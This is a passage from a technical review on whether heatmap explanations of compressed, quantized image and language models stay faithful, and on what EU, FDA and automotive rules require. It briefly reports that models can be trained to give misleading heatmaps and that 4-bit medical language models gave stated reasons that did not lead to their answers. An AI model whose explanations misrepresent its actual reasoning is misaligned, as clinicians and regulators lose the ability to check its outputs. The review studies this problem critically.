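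The first term, $L_{\text{task}}$, is the student's ordinary training loss. $S_j$ and $T_j$ are the student's and the teacher's maps at layer $j$. Dividing each map by its own length gives $\hat{S}_j$ and $\hat{T}_j$, which differ only in pattern, not in overall brightness. The second term adds up the distances between $\hat{S}_j$ and $\hat{T}_j$ over the matched layers. These experiments matched only the last convolutional layer. $\beta$ sets how much matching counts relative to the task loss.

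Suppose the teacher's map has two cells with values 3 and 4. A student's map of 6 and 8 adds nothing to the loss, because both maps become 0.6 and 0.8 after the division. A student's map of 4 and 3 becomes 0.8 and 0.6, which is a distance of about 0.28 from the teacher's. With the $\beta$ of 50 that Park and colleagues used for Grad-CAM maps, that distance adds about 14 to the loss.

They compared several kinds of map. The simplest adds up the squared activations at each position and ignores the class. Training the student to match this map put the brightest point inside the object almost as often (78.49%), but the map as a whole separated the object from the background less well. The best results mostly came from matching Grad-CAM maps for the teacher's top class while randomly leaving out some feature maps at each step, to stop the student from imitating the teacher's maps only superficially.

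The benefit depends on the images. On ImageNet, removing 60% of a network's connections only slightly reduced how often the explanation's brightest point fell on the object, from 91.90% to 91.21%, so there was little to repair. Park and colleagues suspect this is because most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle.

They name quantization as another possible use but did not test it. The method needs training after compression, which ordinary post-training quantization does not include. A developer would have to add it, most naturally through quantization-aware training with the original model's maps as the target. A hospital or car maker that buys a finished model may not have the training data and access to the full-precision model that this requires.

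### A quantized model with a built-in heatmap

Angelakis did train a quantized model to keep its explanations stable. The model, qZACH-ViT, is a small vision transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and processes them in two blocks. After each block, it gives every patch a score for each class. The output for a class is a weighted average of these scores:

$$z = 0.25 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{(1)} + 0.75 \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^{(2)}$$

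Here $e_i^{(1)}$ and $e_i^{(2)}$ are the scores of patch $i$ after the first and second block, and $N$ is the number of patches. An invented image with only four patches shows how they add up:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after block 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after block 2 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the output | 0.875 | 0.4375 | −0.1875 | 0.625 | |

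The output is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, which is also the sum of the four shares. These shares are the model's built-in explanation.

To make the map that a user sees, the software passes each set of scores through a softmax, which makes every value positive and the total 1, and then combines the two sets. Patch 3, which counts against the class, therefore looks faint rather than negative. The values still show the order of the patches within each set, but they no longer add up to the output.

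Even the exact sum is a limited explanation, because the transformer's attention mechanism mixes information from other patches into each patch before the model scores it. A high score in one corner of a scan can therefore reflect something elsewhere in the image.

#### How RASO trains the model

Angelakis also introduced a training method called Recursive Attribution-Stabilized Optimization (RASO). It combines the usual classification loss with an attribution loss:

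$$\mathcal{L}_{attr} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,JS\left(A_q^{(1)}, A_q^{(2)}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,JS\left(A_q, A_{fp}\right)$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two maps differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term compares the maps from the two blocks. The second compares the combined map computed with simulated rounding, $A_q$, with the one computed from the same weights without rounding, $A_{fp}$. This second term is a form of map matching, but its target comes from the model's current weights, whereas Park and colleagues used a fixed original.

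Reducing the attribution loss can make the classification worse, so RASO combines the two as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the classification loss, $g_c$, and the gradient of the attribution loss, $g_a$.
2. Rescale $g_a$ to the same length as $g_c$, and call the result $u$.
3. If $u$ and $g_c$ point in conflicting directions, meaning that their dot product is negative, remove the conflicting part of $u$.
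4. Add a tenth of what remains to $g_c$, and update the weights with the sum.

The third step uses this formula:

$$\tilde{u} = u - \frac{u \cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\, g_c$$

Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_c = (2, 0)$ and $g_a = (-0.3, 0.4)$. Rescaling turns $g_a$ into $(-1.2, 1.6)$. Its first component would undo progress on classification, so RASO removes it and keeps $(0, 1.6)$. The combined gradient is $(2, 0.16)$. The attribution loss can still adjust the second weight, which does not affect classification in this small step. During training, the two gradients conflicted and RASO applied this correction in 45.9% of steps on average.

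#### What survived the conversion to INT8

Angelakis trained the model on seven sets of medical images, covering blood cells, bowel tissue, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin, retinal scans and abdominal CT, with only 50 training images per class. For each set, ten training runs used RASO, ten used the attribution loss without the correction for conflicts, and ten used no attribution loss. Across 3,600 pairs of maps from before and after conversion to INT8, the average rank correlation was 0.9944, where 1 means the patches stay in the same order. The top-10% overlap of about 0.97 mentioned earlier means the maps shared about 19 of their top 20 patches.

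| Training method | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Changed predictions, out of 321,640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attribution loss | 0.9939 | 0.9691 | 95 |
| Attribution loss, no correction | 0.9947 | 0.9701 | 89 |
| RASO | 0.9946 | 0.9684 | 56 |

The maps survived almost equally well without any attribution loss, so RASO cannot be the main reason for their stability. A likelier reason is that all three methods simulated 8-bit rounding during training, so the conversion to actual integers changed little.

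For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about ordinary quantization. The study included an independent full-precision model, but it had no built-in map to compare. A more informative experiment would be to train qZACH-ViT at full precision, quantize the finished model and compare the maps from before and after. Training a second version from the same starting weights, but with simulated rounding, would show how much that kind of training changes the heatmap.

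Cosine similarity can be high even when these maps disagree, partly because of the softmax. Over 196 patches, the softmax can produce a nearly even map, with every value close to 1/196, and any two nearly even maps have a cosine close to 1. With four patches, the maps (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) rank the patches in opposite order, yet their cosine is 0.98. The rank correlation and the overlap do not have this weakness. When Angelakis replaced all the weights with random ones, the rank correlation fell to −0.163, so the value of 0.9944 is good evidence that the conversion itself preserved the maps.

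The attribution loss has a related weakness. A model can lower it by making its maps less specific, because perfectly even maps would reduce both of its terms to zero. Angelakis compared RASO with the uncorrected attribution loss on ten measures. RASO was clearly better on three: two measures of how little the maps changed when slight noise was added to the images, and one of how well the top fifth of patches alone reproduced the original score. It was not clearly better on the other seven, which included deletion and insertion.

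The maps that survived may not have been very good explanations. Before conversion, the built-in map of the models trained with RASO scored only slightly better than a random map on deletion (0.339 against 0.376, where lower is better) and slightly worse on insertion (0.364 against 0.376, where higher is better). Its correlation with the effect of covering each patch was 0.108. The datasets have no expert markings of disease, so the study cannot show whether the maps pointed to the right anatomy. Many of the models were also poor classifiers. On the retinal scans, the RASO models had an average macro-F1 score of 0.274 on a scale from 0 to 1.

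### Other methods and what they cost

Developers could also protect parts of the model, choose a different network or change how it learns. Some of these methods use explanations to guide compression, but researchers have not necessarily checked the compressed model's explanations.

| Method | What researchers measured after quantization | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher precision in early layers | Accuracy, with heatmaps mostly judged by eye | More memory and energy, and more complicated hardware support |
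| A more stable architecture | Heatmap similarity and faithfulness | Often a larger network |
| Importance-guided quantization | Accuracy and size | Computing importance scores, and usually further training |
| Saliency-assisted training | Accuracy, with heatmaps mostly judged by eye | Extra computation at every training step |

#### Higher precision in early layers

Chung and colleagues proposed keeping early layers at higher precision because errors that began there did the most damage to their heatmaps, but they did not test the proposal. The closest test comes from Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks*, who trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Each network had two convolutional layers, which they quantized to different numbers of bits:

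| Bits in layer 1 / layer 2 | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 99.46% | 93.60% | 32.0 million |
| 4 / 4 | 98.70% | 90.35% | 5.04 million |
| 4 / 2 | 98.25% | 89.90% | 3.12 million |
| 2 / 2 | 90.19% | 83.86% | 3.11 million |

Raising only the first layer from 2 to 4 bits recovered most of the lost accuracy with less than 1% more operations. The study did not test the reverse arrangement, with 2 bits in the first layer and 4 in the second, so it cannot show that the first layer matters more. The heatmaps looked sharper at higher precision, but Rezabeyk and colleagues give no similarity scores for them.

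Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, warn that leaving the first or last layer in 32-bit floating point is difficult to implement and uses considerably more energy. Using 8 bits in the early layers and 4 elsewhere would avoid floating point, if the chip supports both.

#### A more stable architecture

Of these four methods, only choosing a different network has numerical evidence about heatmaps after quantization. In the comparison by Rabbi and colleagues, quantizing to 8 bits barely changed DenseNet161's LIME maps but changed EfficientNet-B0's almost completely.

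But DenseNet161's 29 million or so parameters take up about 29 megabytes at 8 bits, while EfficientNet-B0's 5 million or so take up about 21 megabytes at full precision. A developer with enough memory for the quantized DenseNet161 could therefore run EfficientNet-B0 without quantizing it, and its explanations would not drift, unless the chip handles only integers.

#### Importance-guided quantization

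Other methods use an explanation technique to decide which parts of a network need more precision. *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Sabih, Hannig and Teich, 2020) uses DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image, and calculates how much the difference contributed to the output.

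They used these scores in two ways. In the first, each group of weights shares a single value, and errors in important weights count for more when the algorithm chooses that value. In the second, mixed precision, each layer gets its own number of bits. To find which layers need more bits, they distorted one layer at a time and checked whether the network still placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They then lowered the precision of all the layers together, based on how sensitive each was to distortion, before adjusting them one by one.

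The mixed-precision network built by Sabih and colleagues was 91.2% accurate on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. A competing method had reached 92.22% with slightly more bits. Sabih and colleagues did not test whether the quantized networks' explanations stayed the same.

ECQx, the method of Becking and colleagues, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score individual weights. It builds on a method that rounds each weight to the value with the lowest cost. The cost is the squared rounding error plus a charge for uncommon values, because a file with many repeated values compresses better. Zero is usually the most common value, so the method tends to turn many weights into zeros. ECQx changes the cost of choosing zero:

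$$\text{cost of zero} = \rho R \left(w^2 - \lambda \log_2 P_0\right)$$

Here $w$ is the weight, $R$ is its relevance, $P_0$ is the share of weights at zero, $\lambda$ sets how much file size matters and $\rho$ is a scaling factor. Suppose a weight of 0.3 can become either 0 or 0.5, half of the weights are at 0, a quarter are at 0.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If relevance is ignored, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 for zero and 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24 for 0.5. The lower result is chosen, so the weight becomes zero. If the weight is highly relevant and $\rho R$ is 2, the result for zero doubles to 0.38 and the weight becomes 0.5.

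ECQx produced 2- to 5-bit networks with files up to 103 times smaller than the originals, while maintaining or improving accuracy. Becking and colleagues also found that some small weights were highly relevant, especially near the input, which is a good reason not to remove weights by size alone. They measured accuracy, the number of zero weights and file size, but not the quality of the explanations.

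ECQx may well not preserve explanations automatically. It often moves a weight further than plain rounding would, then relies on retraining to restore accuracy. Its relevance scores also combine many images and give more influence to those on which the network is confident, so a weight that matters only for a rare disease could easily get a low score.

Later work continues in this direction. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* lists a framework that uses relevance scores for both pruning and mixed precision, and reports that it made models smaller without loss of accuracy. *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (2025) uses Integrated Gradients and similar techniques to choose which neurons to remove from medical models.

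#### Saliency-assisted training

Rezabeyk and colleagues used the heatmap during training instead. At each step, their method ranks the pixels by the gradient, replaces the least important ones with random values and penalises any change in the output. The loss is

$$L = \mathcal{L}(f(X), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\left(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde{X})\right)$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers, $\tilde{X}$ is the image with the replaced pixels and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the output probabilities differ. The network should learn to ignore pixels that its own gradients mark as unimportant. Unlike map matching, this does not require the new heatmap to resemble an old one.

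The experiment did not include a network of the same precision trained without the penalty, so it cannot show whether the method helps quantized models. Its deletion test results are also unclear. According to the text, the more heavily quantized models lost more accuracy as pixels were deleted, but according to the figure caption, the 4-bit model lost more than the 2-bit one, which the caption presents as a sign of better heatmaps. The images were simple too, with plain backgrounds that make unimportant pixels easy to identify.

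### Does matching only make the model look unchanged?

*Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (2025) argues that a compressed pneumonia model should highlight the same suspicious regions as the full model, so that clinicians can check its recommendations. If the two models' heatmaps agree without being trained to match, that is some evidence that the models work alike. Agreement is weaker evidence if matching the full model's heatmap was one of the training targets.

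Training can change a model's heatmaps without changing its accuracy much. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with a penalty designed to alter their heatmaps. The heatmaps changed radically across the whole validation set, while accuracy barely fell. Map matching uses the same kind of penalty, though not to mislead.

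A student model could match its teacher's Grad-CAM maps without using the same parts of the image. The map shows where the last convolutional layer is active, but each position in that layer of VGG16 receives information from an area 196 pixels wide, in an image that is usually 224 pixels wide. The student could therefore produce the right heat over a bird while using information from the water around it. The penalty also leaves out everything Grad-CAM discards as negative, including evidence against the class.

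Matching can do harm even when the student has no such shortcut. Compression may lead a model to rely on different but equally valid features. Khalid and colleagues found that the heatmaps of some pruned medical models changed but stayed about as faithful as before. Making such a model reproduce the original heatmaps could make its faithful explanations unfaithful.

Park and colleagues warned that their method could create a false sense of security. Besides the random omissions, they offered two pieces of evidence that the matching did more than make the maps look right. First, it also repaired maps from other explanation methods. Although training used only Grad-CAM, the brightest point of the student's relevance-propagation map fell inside the object 64.08% of the time, compared with 53.43% without matching and 65.48% for the teacher. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the manipulation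 by Heo and colleagues also carried over to methods they had not targeted.

The second was a remove-and-retrain test. They erased the pixels that a network's heatmaps ranked highest from all the training images, then trained a new classifier on what was left. This classifier did worse than one trained on images with random pixels erased, and the matched student's heatmaps were almost as good as the teacher's by this measure. But the test shows only that the marked pixels help to identify the object, not that the student used them. A student that copied the teacher's maps perfectly while relying on the background would get the same score as the teacher.

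#### Testing with reversed backgrounds

The best evidence on the objection comes from *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), which added map matching to distillation and then tested what the students relied on. In the training images, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so a student could succeed using only the background. The teacher had learned, with guidance, to focus on the bird. At test time, the researchers reversed the backgrounds.

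| Student network | Accuracy on reversed backgrounds, ordinary distillation | With map matching |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 23.1% | 37.0% |

The teacher's accuracy on these images was 61.2%. Matching closed between 29% and 36% of the gap, so it changed the students' predictions as well as their heatmaps. But the students still did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, which means the background still misled them more often than not. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose their training settings using validation images that included reversed backgrounds, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do.

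Matching was most useful when data was scarce. It raised a student's agreement with its teacher from 55.5% to 61.7% with 50 images per class from ImageNet, but only from 81.2% to 81.6% with the full dataset. This could matter in medicine, where a developer may have few images for retraining a compressed model.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested distillation, using student models that did not start from the teacher's weights. A quantized model starts from the original model's weights, so it may be less likely to learn a new shortcut. The risk should be lowest if the developer only rounds the weights, and highest if the developer then retrains the model for a long time on a small set of images from one hospital.

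#### What would expose a superficial match?

A suitable test changes the image and leaves the heatmap out of the comparison. Suppose a chest X-ray model relies on a cloudy patch in the lung, and a developer trains two quantized copies to match its heatmaps. The copies differ only in their training images. These are invented pneumonia scores for one scan:

| | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
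| Brightest point of the heatmap | Cloudy patch | Cloudy patch | Cloudy patch |
| Score for the unedited scan | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Score with the patch replaced by healthy lung | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Score with the metal letter removed | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Copy A responds to both edits as the original model does. Copy B depends mainly on the letter at the edge of the film, but neither its heatmap nor its score for the unedited scan shows this. The replacement has to look realistic, as in deletion tests.

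This works only if the tester thinks to check for the letter. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes models that learned a planted cue, such as a tag on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. A developer could test heatmap matching in the same way, by adding a tag to the pneumonia images used to retrain the compressed model, while training it to match the original model's heatmaps for the untagged versions. The developer would then put the tag on healthy scans. If the compressed model's pneumonia score rises sharply while its heatmaps still match, the matching has hidden a change in what the model relies on. Comparing it with a second copy, retrained on the same images without matching, would show whether matching reduced the model's dependence on the tag or only made it harder to see.

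## What do regulators and technical standards require of explanations?

No law or standard appears to set a minimum score for the faithfulness of an explanation, or a test specifically for quantized models. From August 2028, the EU will require makers of most medical AI to help users interpret its output, but the law contains no test of whether an explanation is faithful. The rules for automated driving mainly concern whether the vehicle drives safely. The clearest statement that an explanation should reflect how a system works is in a non-binding US government report.

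In the EU, medical AI falls under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, a general law on AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes nonbinding guidance. For vehicles, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation on automated driving in June 2026, and manufacturers also follow three voluntary safety standards, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. The main documents that deal with explanations in any kind of product are NIST IR 8312, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the technical documents IEEE 7001, IEEE 2894 and ISO/IEC TS 6254.

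| | Is it binding? | Does it require an explanation? | Does it require evidence of faithfulness? | Does compressing an approved model trigger a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for most medical AI from August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output | No explicit test | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Only general information about the device | No | Yes, if the change could affect safety or performance |
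| FDA rules on device changes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and no authorized plan covers it |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | No | No | No | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Yes, once in force, in countries that apply it | A safety case, not reasons for each decision | No | Separate rules cover software updates |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Only if a law or contract adopts them | Not for each decision | No | The maker has to review its own safety evidence |
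| NIST IR 8312 | No | Yes | In principle, but without a test | No |
| IEEE 7001 | No | Yes, at higher levels | Information must be honest, but there is no test | No |
| IEEE 2894, ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | No, they describe methods | No | No |

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

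The Act does not name any type of explanation, so a maker might comply by providing good instructions, without a heatmap. But if the maker supplies a heatmap to help radiologists interpret the output, and the heatmap misrepresents the model, they can hardly do so correctly. An unfaithful heatmap could therefore breach the Act. This is an inference from the Act's general wording, and the Act gives inspectors no measure of faithfulness for enforcing it.

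The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, interprets the law more strictly. In its answers to manufacturers' questions, the group describes explainability as a binding obligation for high-risk medical AI and expects manufacturers to provide interpretation tools that make the output "meaningful and trustworthy" (MDCG, 2025). The answers are not legally binding and don't include a way to test such tools.

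Medical AI is high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it before sale. This applies to devices in class IIa and above, which include most medical AI. A model that a hospital builds and uses only in-house is usually exempt, so the hospital could quantize it without having to meet Articles 13 and 14. MDCG recognises that in-house AI has its own risks and promises further guidance.

#### Does a patient have a right to an explanation?

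Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The organisation that used the AI has to provide it. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, so it does not cover an ordinary X-ray classifier or a car.

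EU data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerned a woman denied a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A company would struggle to meet that standard with an explanation computed on a different model from the one it used. But the right covers only fully automated decisions, so it rarely helps a patient whose doctor makes the diagnosis.

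#### When do the rules apply?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older guides, including MDCG's, still give August 2027 as the date for medical devices.

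The amendments did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the Act's classification of systems as high-risk, which does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

#### Why are cars treated differently?

Annex I of the Act lists EU medical device law in Section A, so medical AI has to meet the Act's requirements, including Articles 13 and 14. It lists vehicle law in Section B, so almost all requirements for AI in vehicles come from vehicle rules instead. The Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to car makers directly.

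Medical devices may eventually get similar treatment. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B. The July 2026 amendments did this for machinery but left medical devices in Section A. The amendments allow the Commission to limit individual duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2027, a year before the duties start to apply to medical devices.

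### What the FDA expects

US law does not generally require a medical device to explain its output. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The principles, which are not binding, encourage makers to tell users how a device reached a result, but only "when available".

However, an explanation can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, but a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug might, if it meets the other conditions.

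The statute has no test for whether a model's written reason is the real basis for its recommendation. In tests by Kim and colleagues, 4-bit medical models often gave reasons that did not lead to the answers they had given. A clinician could review such a reason carefully and learn little about why the model chose the drug.

The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 covering the whole life cycle of AI-enabled devices. It had not finalized the draft by October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalizing it was among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months.

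#### The August 2026 discussion paper

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* was meant to collect opinions. It is not draft or final guidance, and it does not set out what evidence the agency expects from makers. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

According to Knobbe Martens, a law firm, the paper suggests judging risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on an error. It also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors. National Law Review (2026) describes two parts, benchmark tests followed by a clinical evaluation. Neither part tests faithfulness, so a quantized model could pass both and still give misleading reasons. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one 4-bit version of Llama3-8B became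 more accurate on health questions while its reasons became less faithful.

The discussion paper also raises the possibility of monitoring a medical product's underlying general-purpose model, which may belong to another company. Such monitoring matters for quantization because that company could switch to a lower-precision version to save money, and the explanations might then change even though the maker of the medical product had changed nothing.

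### When does a compressed medical model need a new review?

If a maker quantizes a model before its first approval, the quantized model is the product under review, and the rules on changes to approved products don't apply. The main risk is that the maker submits evidence from the full-precision version. The EU Medical Device Regulation addresses this risk for software in general by requiring technical documentation to show that the maker validated the software "as used in the finished device", on all the hardware configurations the maker lists.

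That requirement is useful because the same INT8 file can give different answers on different processors, as Shin found. Under the regulation, testing a full-precision model on a workstation should not be enough for a portable scanner that runs an INT8 version. The regulation does not mention heatmaps, but the requirement arguably extends to them if the maker presents them as part of what the device does.

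#### Changes after approval in the EU

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition: a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

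Suppose a maker of an approved X-ray system releases an INT8 update that it had not planned. These are invented test results:

| | Approved version | INT8 update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Average drop in the disease score when healthy lung replaces the highlighted area | 0.62 | 0.14 |

After the update, the highlighted area has much less effect on the score, so the heatmaps are probably less faithful. If radiologists need the heatmap to interpret the output, the update could affect compliance with Articles 13 and 14, which are among the high-risk requirements, and count as a substantial modification. A maker who checks only accuracy would miss this and may conclude that no new assessment is necessary, because accuracy has barely changed and the intended purpose is the same.

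If the maker had described the INT8 update in the original assessment, the update would not meet the definition. Describing an update in advance lets the assessor examine the quantized version, or at least the tests it must pass, before anyone uses it.

A hospital or software supplier that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes responsible for it as the new provider. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. For a quantized model, that access could include the full-precision version, which the new provider would need to measure attribution drift.

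The Commission applies a much cruder rule to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind many chatbots. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Post-training quantization takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would not cross the threshold even if it greatly changed the model's explanations.

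#### Products already on sale

The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model. If a company sells the first unit of an X-ray system in May 2028, it can keep selling identical units after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements.

If the company releases an INT8 version in 2029, it will have to decide whether quantization is a significant design change. If it is, the new version must meet all the high-risk requirements. The European Union gives no rule for compression, so companies have a reason to describe quantization as a minor technical step to keep the exemption.

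Under medical device law, the notified body that approved a device must generally also approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. A change can pass this test and fail the AI Act's, or the reverse, so OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* recommends two explicit checks.

#### Changes after approval in the United States

For most medical devices, FDA regulations require a new submission when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer first judges whether a change meets this threshold. If it decides that no submission is needed, it records its reasons and releases the change. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes directs manufacturers to consider new risks and any significant effect on clinical performance.

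Average accuracy is a poor basis for that decision because it can stay almost the same while many individual outputs change, as happened in one of the mammography models that Kotla and Gomez quantized. Such changes should count as a possible effect on safety even if nobody looks at the heatmaps. A change only in the heatmaps could be significant if clinicians use them to accept or reject findings, but the regulation does not settle this.

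A maker can avoid a new submission by getting approval for a change in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current final edition of the guidance on how to do this. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

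The FDA reviews the plan with the device. According to National Law Review, an approved plan can authorize future modifications along with the original product. The maker then has to follow the plan, and a change outside it may need a new submission.

A maker could use such a plan for quantization, specifying an INT8 version, the processors that will run it, and limits on prediction flips and loss of faithfulness. The maker would have to propose the limits itself and convince the FDA that they were strict enough. It could also leave explanations out of the plan.

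### What the rules for automated driving require

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations of this kind. The forum adopted two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles before sale. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries implement through their own laws.

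Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, because governments have at least six months to object after the UN notifies them. Countries outside the treaty, including the United States, do not have to apply it.

Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulations, track tests and road tests among the required evidence for the parallel global version. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after release. A manufacturer could include heatmaps in the safety case to show what its detector responds to, but good test results are the main evidence.

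National rules in the UK and the United States also do not require driving software to give reasons for its decisions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally, and provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the road safety agency requires them to report certain crashes.

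#### What would an investigator have to work with?

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and brakes by itself within its lane, requires only a limited log. The car has to record events such as the system switching on, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre, but it does not have to record every object the detector found or the confidence scores.

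In the earlier crash example, the investigator needed to know that the car's INT8 detector gave the cyclist a confidence of only 0.42. A log with just the minimum events would not contain that number, but Regulation No. 157 does require the record to identify the software version present at the time, which would help the investigator obtain the right file.

UN Regulation No. 156 governs vehicle software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system, and may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. An unplanned switch to INT8 would have to go through this process. The assessment concerns the approved vehicle's behaviour, so a change in the heatmaps alone would probably not affect approval.

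A person injured by an automated car or a medical device may not need an explanation of the AI model to win compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

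#### Does the deployed model have to match the tested one?

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian. Manufacturers sort driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous, then try to reduce the hazardous ones. Quantization can change how a situation should be sorted. For example, a cyclist at dusk may be a known safe case for the full-precision detector but a hazardous one for its INT8 copy, so the manufacturer cannot assume that safety evidence for the original detector still holds.

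ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends automotive safety practice to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later replace with a full standard. It covers confidence in the frameworks and tools that developers use to build AI models, which would naturally include a tool that converts a model to INT8. It relies on an argument supported by evidence and sets no universal pass mark.

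The third edition of UL 4600, from 2023, also requires a safety case but does not set pass/fail limits on performance. The maker must update the case as the vehicle changes and choose measurements that show whether the case's claims remain true. A maker that relied on heatmaps in its safety case could measure attribution drift, but the standard does not require it.

ISO 26262, an older standard on faults in vehicle electronics, has the most specific rule about differences between tested and deployed software. Developers who test software outside its target environment must analyse how the two environments differ and plan further tests to cover the differences. The 2018 edition gives the example of test and target processors with different bit widths. Quantization raises a similar problem, although ISO 26262 covers whether software works correctly, not whether a heatmap explains it.

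An engineer could apply the same principle to explanations. If the car runs an INT8 detector but the workstation computes heatmaps on the full-precision model, the engineer would list the differences and test whether they matter. ISO 26262 would require this only if the heatmaps were part of the safety evidence.

### What do standards for explanations add?

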